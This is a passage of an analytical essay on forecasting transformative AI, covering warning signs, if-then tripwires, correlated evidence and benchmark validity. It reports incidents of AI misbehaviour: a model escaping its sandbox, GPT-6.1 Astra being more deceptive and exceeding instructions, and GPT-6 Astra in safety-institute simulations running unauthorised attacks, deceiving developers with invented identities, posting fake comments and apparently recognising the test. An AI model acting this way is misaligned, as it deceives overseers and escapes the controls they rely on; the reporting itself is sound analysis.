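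Grace thought concern about most dangers builds gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Worry about recombinant DNA began with a few scientists and grew, despite opposition from colleagues, until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss limits on their own experiments. Concern about the ozone layer also grew without a single alarm. Some people investigated early, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and countries then began banning the chemicals responsible. Even a signal as apparently unmistakable as the bombing of Hiroshima had not led Japan to surrender when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

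These cases are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but weaker evidence that they will act fast enough. Concern over DNA and ozone had years to spread. COVID-19 moved faster, and Grace found that people hardly ever agreed on the right amount of caution. She conceded that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. She also noticed that worries often become partisan, and people then voice them freely among allies while opponents mock them. Public concern about AI could therefore rise without any agreement on what to do.

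Her most useful point for forecasters may be that people build fire alarms. Someone chose the density of smoke that sets off the alarm, installed the detector and taught everyone to go outside. Writing an evacuation rule long before a fire, and from a distance, doesn't make a person look frightened, and neither does saying beforehand, "I'm not worried yet, but if the alarm goes off I'll leave." An alarm can still be badly set, and a dormitory alarm that goes off for burnt toast is no better at judging fires than the residents are.

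### Tripwires and the price of acting

A tripwire is an indicator threshold tied in advance to a specified action. The promise to take that action is an if-then commitment. For example, a company might say that if a model can break into well-defended computer systems without help, the company will not release it until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. The commitment has to name the ability, the test, the action and the person who decides whether the model has passed. Such commitments are attractive because people settle what the sign means before it appears, when nobody yet knows whose product it will delay.

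Where should the threshold be? Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of L if it is. If the danger has probability *p*, acting saves *p* × L on average, so it pays when

*p* > C ÷ L

A hypothetical government is considering preparations that would avert $40 billion of damage. It starts from a 10% forecast and can wait for the sign used in earlier examples. The forecast would rise to 25% if the sign appeared and fall to about 5% if it did not.

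| Cost of preparing | Probability needed | At 10%, before the sign | At 25%, if it appears | At 5%, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5% | Act | Act | Act |
| $6 billion | 15% | Don't act | Act | Don't act |
| $16 billion | 40% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

A tripwire is worth setting only in the middle row. If preparing costs $1 billion, waiting for the sign is a mistake, as Yudkowsky thought it was for early safety research. If preparing costs $6 billion, the government should act on the sign even though three out of four warnings will be false, because each time it spends $6 billion to avert an average loss of $10 billion.

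A late sign reduces L, the loss that preparations can avert. If preparations that begin when the sign appears can avert only $20 billion, the government needs a probability of 30%, rather than 15%, to justify spending $6 billion. The sign raises the forecast only to 25%, so it no longer justifies the spending.

The rule also makes disagreement among experts less of an obstacle, because forecasters only have to agree on whether the probability is above the threshold. If the danger were AI outdoing every expert before 2029, Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50% and Erdil's of around 20% would both exceed the 15% threshold, so both men could support the $6 billion plan.

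But the rule gives strange results when the possible loss is enormous. Against a loss of $10 trillion, $6 billion of preparation would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.06%. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any precaution. They add that the harms of acting too early are easy to underestimate. Regulations can favour large companies over new ones, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that were never attempted.

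### Thresholds for action or for review

Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for preferring regular assessment to automatic responses: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They also note that no single advance, such as AI passing professional exams, has changed policy dramatically.

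This record counts against simply waiting for impressive results. It is weaker evidence against tripwires, because governments had not promised to act if AI passed a bar exam. In the same review, the RAND researchers recommend "explicit triggers for reassessment," such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger obliges officials to meet and reconsider but leaves the response open. That avoids committing a government to a bad plan, but it also lets officials put off the decision that a tripwire was meant to force.

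The researchers choose a trigger to suit each policy. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should be based on demonstrated abilities and the shorter plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can start once job losses are observed, but only if governments have already built the programmes, which takes years. The researchers admit that if AGI-level abilities arrive in the late 2020s, there may not be time to observe, reassess and then act.

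### OpenAI's threshold and the shelved model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might meet the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

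OpenAI had therefore acted, at some cost, before it was sure that a model had crossed the line. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also revising its framework after Astra neared the threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20% in compute. A revision made with new evidence may well be an improvement, but a company that can rewrite a commitment just as it starts to matter is not firmly bound by it. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

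The next model gives better evidence that a warning can stop a release. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) said the company would not release the model. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task. OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model while it works on these faults.

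OpenAI didn't need a fire alarm in this case, because it controlled its own product and didn't have to convince anyone else. The test results also concerned one model's conduct, not how soon AI would transform society. The episode is evidence against the idea that institutions never act on a warning, but we can infer little from it about whether they would act on a more general one.

OpenAI also had reasons not to act. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson saw signs that investors disliked the talk of safety problems. He thought OpenAI had decided correctly but that no private company should make that decision, since its rivals might release their models regardless.

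Such rivalry weakens any commitment that binds a single company. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model a month later, a pause averts very little, so L shrinks while the cost in lost business grows. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement's organisers cited this decision. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, a forecaster who had relied on those commitments to make the company act on a future sign would have had to revise the forecast.

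The evidence was also open to dispute, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests in which the already released GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It also often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so the attacks could be dismissed as play-acting. The institute's Robert Kirk, whom Jackson quotes, still found them concerning, partly because the model attacked targets it had described as real.

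### Responses that needed wider agreement

Companies and governments mostly got no further than proposals when a response required several of them to move together.

| When in 2026 | Response | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US government asks OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | A request to one company |
| August | OpenAI pauses frontier training | Done |
| September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discusses a joint pause with rival companies | Only proposed |
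| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Done |
| September | Leading researchers call for ways to pause AI research that AI itself carries out | Only proposed |
| December | OpenAI suggests thresholds that all developers would share | Only proposed, with the first threshold undefined |

The US government's request to OpenAI in June went further than the review that Sarma and colleagues recommend. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. The request shows that officials can respond to a particular model without waiting for experts to agree about AGI, though making a request is easier than passing a law.

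Altman raised the joint pause at a staff meeting, after public warnings from former researchers and several resignations. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A company in that position gives up less by slowing down, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its caution was a response to danger.

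The researchers made their appeal in a white paper on 28 September. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. They warned that AI able to automate its own development might make a year's progress in weeks, as Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They thought this was far from certain, since limited compute or diminishing returns could prevent it. They asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause some work, because "the window for action may close" once the acceleration begins.

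In 2021, Grace suggested that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger. By that standard, the white paper was a fairly loud alarm, since it made worry about very fast AI progress respectable inside the companies driving that progress. Yudkowsky had allowed that something like this might happen, but only very shortly before the end.

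In December, OpenAI proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each agreed limit. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes the first check as a test of how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not say what the threshold would be or how a developer would pass. Common rules would address the problem of rivals carrying on alone, but these rules cannot serve as a tripwire until they specify a threshold and a test.

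Forecasters reacted faster than anyone else. By 19 November, when Croxton (2026) published *‘I was seriously wrong’*, some experts were saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Earlier that month, AI Futures had shortened its timelines, partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated that progress most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If voters learn about progress later than specialists do, a response that depends on them will also start later.

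Legislators had drafted plans but passed none of them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect 18 months after it passed, so they would start in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters gave median dates for AI able to replace a company's programmers, and the earliest was November 2027, some months before those measures would start. Such a law would be in force years before transformative AI if that arrives in the mid-2030s, and the autumn of 2026 will then look like the gradual build-up of concern that Grace described. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that autumn will look much more like the late and disputed alarm that Yudkowsky expected.

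## Whether the signs are distinct and independent

By the end of 2026, many signs suggested progress toward transformative AI. AI was completing longer tasks, AI companies were earning more, and forecasters had come to expect transformative AI sooner. A forecaster who treats these as separate evidence will adjust the forecast once for each. But if all three happened because companies were using far more compute, the forecaster has counted much the same evidence three times.

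### Different signs with a shared cause

Two signs can measure different things, and neither may cause the other, without being conditionally independent. They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the outcome is coming, seeing one tells us nothing about the other. As an equation, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(A and B | outcome) = P(A | outcome) × P(B | outcome)

Forecasters can multiply the signs' likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent of one another given that the outcome is coming, and also given that it is not.

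| Two signs | Do they differ in meaning? | Does one cause the other? | Are they conditionally independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on a coding test and on a maths test | Yes | Probably not | No, if the same training method raises both |
| AI companies' revenue and their spending on compute | Yes | Yes, in both directions | No |
| Two blood tests for one disease, with unrelated errors | No | No | Yes |

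Results on the two blood tests are correlated across patients because people with the disease tend to test positive on both. But among people who all have the disease, one positive result doesn't make the other more likely, so a doctor can multiply the two likelihood ratios. Correlation between signs is a problem only if it remains among cases with the same outcome.

Coding and maths scores are probably not independent signs that transformative AI is near. Reinforcement learning suits both subjects, so a company that improves its reinforcement learning should see both scores rise, whether or not transformative AI is near.

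Forecasts can also share a cause. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it, but the people using these methods had seen much of the same news. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for an even chance moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier over the following year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Prediction-market traders could react to the same two products.

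The AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting automated coding overlap even more. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each method sets only how much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, and the forecasters then put that amount into the same model of AI progress. If that model's growth rate for effective compute is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction, even if they agree closely.

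### What double counting costs

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% probability and then sees five fairly weak signs of it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are conditionally independent, their joint likelihood ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and Bayes' rule raises the forecast to about 96%.

A simple model shows what happens if the signs are correlated. Each sign is a numerical reading that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The average reading is higher if the outcome is coming, but the spread is the same either way. All the signs are equally strong, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, whether or not the outcome is coming. A correlation of 0 means that two readings are unrelated, and 1 means that they move in lockstep. Under these assumptions, *n* signs are worth as much as

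*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and in this model correlation divides the sum of the logarithms by 1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ. With five signs and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. The joint likelihood ratio is about 3.7 instead of 243.

| Correlation | Effective number of signs | Joint likelihood ratio | Forecast |
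|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

One sign alone would have raised the forecast to 25%, and at a correlation of 0.8, all five raise it to only 29%. More signs of the same kind would hardly help, since even a hundred would leave the forecast at about 30%. One more sign, independent of the first five, would raise it from 29% to 55%.

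Real signs won't fit the model exactly. Many are yes-or-no events, some are much stronger than others, and some pairs are more closely related. A weak sign that closely tracks a strong one may add nothing. But the table shows that two people could agree about every sign individually and still end up at 96% and 29%, because they differ on a number that forecasters rarely state.

### How much benchmark scores have in common

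The best data on how signs of AI progress move together come from benchmarks. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why benchmark scores rise and fall together. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most of their variance. If one such quantity explains most of the variance, a model's score on one benchmark is a good guide to its scores on the rest.

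*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The snapshot covered 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitated paid professional work or the use of software tools, and most of the others tested academic knowledge and reasoning. The table compares Zhu's result with those of *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

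| Analysis | Sample | Variance the largest factor explains | Further factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | None |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | None |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset combining many benchmarks | Almost 70% | Up to two |
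| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later | About half | One, borderline |

In tests of human intelligence, the largest factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in scores, according to Krakauer. In most cases, the largest factor explains more of the variance in AI models' scores than in people's.

Some researchers find more factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found support for five, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu explains that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Even when there are several factors, one can matter far more than the rest. In Kearns's analysis, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the benchmarks had in common.

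Part of this common factor reflects the passage of time. New models are better than old ones at almost everything, so two benchmarks will be correlated across models of different ages even if they test largely unrelated abilities. When Zhu adjusted each benchmark for the models' release dates, the largest factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, running from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. When Krakauer made a similar adjustment, the largest factor's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that are unusually good at one thing for their age thus still tend to be unusually good at others.

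The variation left after removing the largest factor is small but has a pattern. Krakauer found that scores on hard science questions and competition mathematics still rose together, as did scores on school-level arithmetic problems and short programming tasks. But models that did better than expected on the science questions tended to do worse than expected on the arithmetic and programming. Epoch AI found a weaker second factor, on which models scored higher if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness."

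These smaller factors have some practical value. Zhu predicted each of the four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, while three factors explained 81%. The advantage reversed with a different family of statistical methods, although those methods fitted the data less well. By a rule Zhu set in advance, the work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. They correlated almost as strongly with the academic benchmarks as with one another.

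The largest factor may also have become less dominant since developers introduced reasoning models. Krakauer found that this factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's later, much larger sample still has a dominant factor.

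### From correlated models to correlated futures

The average correlation between Zhu's 12 benchmarks was 0.79, so by the formula above they would be worth about 1.2 independent signs. Krakauer's average correlation after adjusting for date was 0.71, which would make five benchmarks worth about 1.3.

These figures are only suggestive because they are correlations across models, whereas the formula requires correlations across possible futures with the same outcome. For example, among the futures in which transformative AI arrives by 2036, do those with unusually high coding scores in 2028 also have unusually high maths scores? Nobody can measure this directly, because only one future will happen.

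The correlation across futures could be lower than the correlation across models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. METR's results, for instance, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. The correlation could also be higher, because a collapse in investment would probably slow progress on every benchmark. The data make serious double counting likely but don't show that 0.8 is the right number.

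How long the correlation will last depends on its cause. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that improve together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence for it.

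Five rising benchmark scores give a forecaster fewer than five independent signs of progress. They may all measure one ability (a "deep" world), or they may largely measure how much money developers have spent (a "contingent" world). In a contingent world, the scores could separate if developers ran short of money and had to choose what to improve, and a high score would be a poor guide to abilities that nobody had paid to develop.

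### Multiplying along a chain

Counting related signs as independent makes a forecast too high. Treating related steps as independent makes it too low. The chance that three steps all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This equation is always true. The mistake is to use B's initial probability instead of its probability given that A has happened.

An outcome might require five steps, each with a 90% chance if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, each step starts with a 50% chance. The probability of all five is about 30%, nearly all of it from futures in which progress is fast. Multiplying five 50% chances together gives only 3%, because it ignores that each success makes fast progress more likely. Given the earlier successes, the chance of the next step rises from 50% for the first to 82% for the second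 and about 90% for the rest.

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. Once Trump had passed the first four, these numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Whatever had helped Trump pass the first four stages was likely to help with the others.

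Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at estimating the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded, because they struggle to imagine how much an unexpected success would change their minds. He thinks they also forget that there may be a way around a stage, and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Anyone who refuses to give a stage more than 80% can therefore make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. However, a famous upset is a biased example, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

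### The 2043 estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 comes from the best-known chain of this kind in AI forecasting. They define "human cost" as less than $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot body.

| Step | Probability given the other steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
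| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The five technical steps have a joint probability of about 1.1%, and the other five reduce it to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." They defend theirs by arguing that the steps are too general to bypass and that their estimates are conditional. For example, in a world on track for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today. They also expect a higher risk of war and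 engineered pandemics, but a lower risk of natural pandemics.

So they avoided the crude version of the mistake, but there are reasons to doubt that they adjusted their estimates enough. Their case for caution about algorithms relies partly on slow progress in robot walking and self-driving cars. If researchers invented the algorithms anyway, that slow progress would have been a poor guide, and cheap robots should look more likely too. Similarly, the risk of derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan, because an invasion could shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. If other countries had already expanded production massively, losing Taiwan might matter much less.

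Success at one step can also make up for failure at another. An efficient algorithm would reduce the number of chips the world needs, and better chips would make an inefficient algorithm affordable. The chain includes five kinds of event that could derail progress but none, such as a government crash programme, that could rescue it. By these estimates, the world is off track in about 99% of futures. If a rescue succeeded in only 3% of those, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to more than 3%.

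Raising every step to 80% would give a total of 11%, and raising them all to 90% would give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think getting above 10% requires probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Yudkowsky would answer that high conditional probabilities are often correct, even when they sound overconfident. For example, Silver's last two stages needed probabilities of about 90% and 80% to match the prediction markets.

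Breaking a forecast into steps is still useful. One person who replied to Yudkowsky's essay recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did this all the time. Others objected that the word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss any such forecast without finding an error in it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published every number and invited readers to substitute their own, so critics can dispute individual estimates, such as the one about Taiwan, as well as the total.

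Events may soon test how closely the steps are connected. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Such AI would not by itself meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' definition, which requires cheap robots and mass deployment. But it could work on algorithms, learning methods, chip design and robotics, so its arrival should raise several of their estimates at once.

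Adding up the probabilities of alternative routes to an outcome can produce an error in the other direction. If five routes each have a 20% chance, adding them gives 100%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% if the routes are independent, and only 20% if they all depend on the same breakthrough.

### When one outcome gets two dates

People can estimate conditional probabilities correctly only if they notice how the events are related. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that even experts can miss a close logical connection.

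Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence, the survey's term for machines that can do every task. Others answered one about the full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do every occupation. The researchers put full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence, although it should come no later, since occupations are made up of tasks.

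| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, note a similar gap in the 2016 survey, between questions that they call logically equivalent.

Sarma and colleagues' explanation, that full automation also requires deployment, does not fit the wording, because both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues mention two possibilities: some respondents may have ignored this instruction, or respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which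 explanation is right.

They also suggest that thinking about difficult cases one at a time may have made full automation seem further away, which resembles the problem with long chains. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. If this affected their answers, a forecaster who lists many steps could get a later date just from making the list.

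Wording affects answers in other ways too. People asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put it 34 years away. More recent results are hard to compare with either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. The institute's definition covered only non-physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. That seems easier to meet than the 2023 definition of high-level machine intelligence, yet the date is slightly later. One reason may be that the institute also required a commercially available product and required most of the panel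 to agree.

Forecasts put high-level machine intelligence in 2047 and full automation in 2116, but much of that gap may come from how the questions were worded. The gap is therefore no evidence that the first would give 69 years' warning of the second.

### How to count signs that overlap

The simplest remedy is to group signs by cause rather than by subject, and give each group roughly the weight of one sign. Zhu's correlations suggest that work-related and academic benchmarks should mostly count as one group, even though their subjects differ. Grouping is crude, because the groups can also be related. For example, revenue pays for compute, which raises benchmark scores.

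A more exact method is to estimate how likely each sign is, given those that have already appeared. Suppose two signs each have a 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The first appears, and the forecast rises from 10% to 25%. The forecaster now judges that the second has a 90% chance of appearing if transformative AI is coming and a 60% chance if it is not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 instead of 3, and seeing it raises the forecast to 33% instead of 50%. Not seeing it would be more surprising and would lower the forecast to about 8%, below the original 10%, because the likelihood ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25.

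A forecaster with many signs can draw a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each event and arrows to each node from the events that directly affect its probability. It resembles Cremer and Whittlestone's map of milestones, but each node also has a table of probabilities. Suppose that compute grows quickly in 75% of futures in which transformative AI is coming and in 25% of the others. Five signs each have an 80% chance of appearing if compute grows quickly and cannot appear otherwise. Each sign then has the usual 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI is coming and 20% chance if it is not. But a single sign is enough to prove that compute is growing quickly, so the forecast rises to 25% whether one sign appears or all five. A forecaster who could measure the growth in compute directly would not need the signs.

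The network makes the forecaster's assumptions visible, but its probabilities are still judgements, and there can be many of them. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. If the forecaster leaves out a cause that several signs share, the network will again double-count the evidence from those signs.

The last remedy is to look for signs that could diverge from the rest. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract attention, so a search may turn up unrepresentative exceptions.

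Zhu offers a two-part check for a new benchmark. The first part tests whether the benchmark forms a separate factor after all scores are adjusted for release date. The second tests whether several factors from the old benchmarks predict the new scores better than a single average does. A benchmark that passes neither part is probably measuring the same general progress as the others. Passing both shows that a benchmark is different, but not that it is useful for forecasting. Its scores could diverge from the others because it measures an ability that transformative AI will need or because it measures something irrelevant to transformative AI, and a forecaster still has to judge which.

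## Whether a measured sign keeps its meaning

Forecasters choose a sign because they think AI would need some ability to produce it. They measure the sign rather than the ability, and over several years the sign can become a poor indicator of that ability. For example, an AI might pass an exam because it has learned the subject or because its developer trained it on the answers, and the score would be the same.

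The sign from earlier examples has a 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. If developers also have a 50% chance in either case of finding a shortcut that produces the sign without the underlying ability, the sign fails to appear only when both the ability and the shortcut are missing. Its chances therefore rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.33, so seeing the sign raises a 10% forecast to 13% instead of 25%. Not seeing it still halves the odds of transformative AI (0.2 ÷ 0.4), as it did before, so a shortcut makes passing a test weaker evidence without changing how much can be learned from a failure.

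### How AI can pass without the ability

A benchmark is **saturated** when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, the best system scored 39% and specialists in each field scored 65%. By the end of 2025, the leading models scored above 90% on its most carefully checked questions. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so this pace is normal. "AI beats specialists at GPQA" was a reasonable sign to choose in 2023, but forecasters can now learn almost nothing more from the benchmark.

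METR's own tests had the same problem. The tasks it used to measure its first time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and models could do many of them by the time of its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR added longer tasks, but models had nearly saturated those by its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

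**Contamination** occurs when a test's questions or answers get into the training data, so that a model can recall what it was supposed to work out. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. In September 2025 Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest that sets new problems each year. Anyone who took GPT-4's success on the old problems as a sign of real programming skill would have been up to two and a half years early.

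**Optimisation toward the test.** In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, came second. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena then tightened its rules for developers. A company can also optimise for a benchmark unintentionally, by training a model on many tasks that happen to resemble it. Tests with few questions near the limit of AI's ability are especially vulnerable. *How to game the METR plot* argues that time horizons have this weakness and that, given the curve METR fits, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend.

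A measured sign can mislead when people are wrong about what the task requires. The clearest case is the Winograd schemas, which a panellist picked in Yudkowsky's story. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," the word "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small," it means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, because he thought a machine would need common sense to get them right. Language models passed 90% in 2019, while still making absurd mistakes about everyday situations. Writing new sentences of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the main error was assuming that they required common sense.

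People will probably keep making this error, because their sense of what is hard is a bad guide to what is hard for AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared how hard people and AI models found 19 kinds of simple question. The correlation was −0.64, so the kinds that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects in pictures, which models often got wrong.

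### A model's best and its usual performance

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group are close variants, with changes such as different names or a rearranged picture. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it tried each question in a group four times.

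| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

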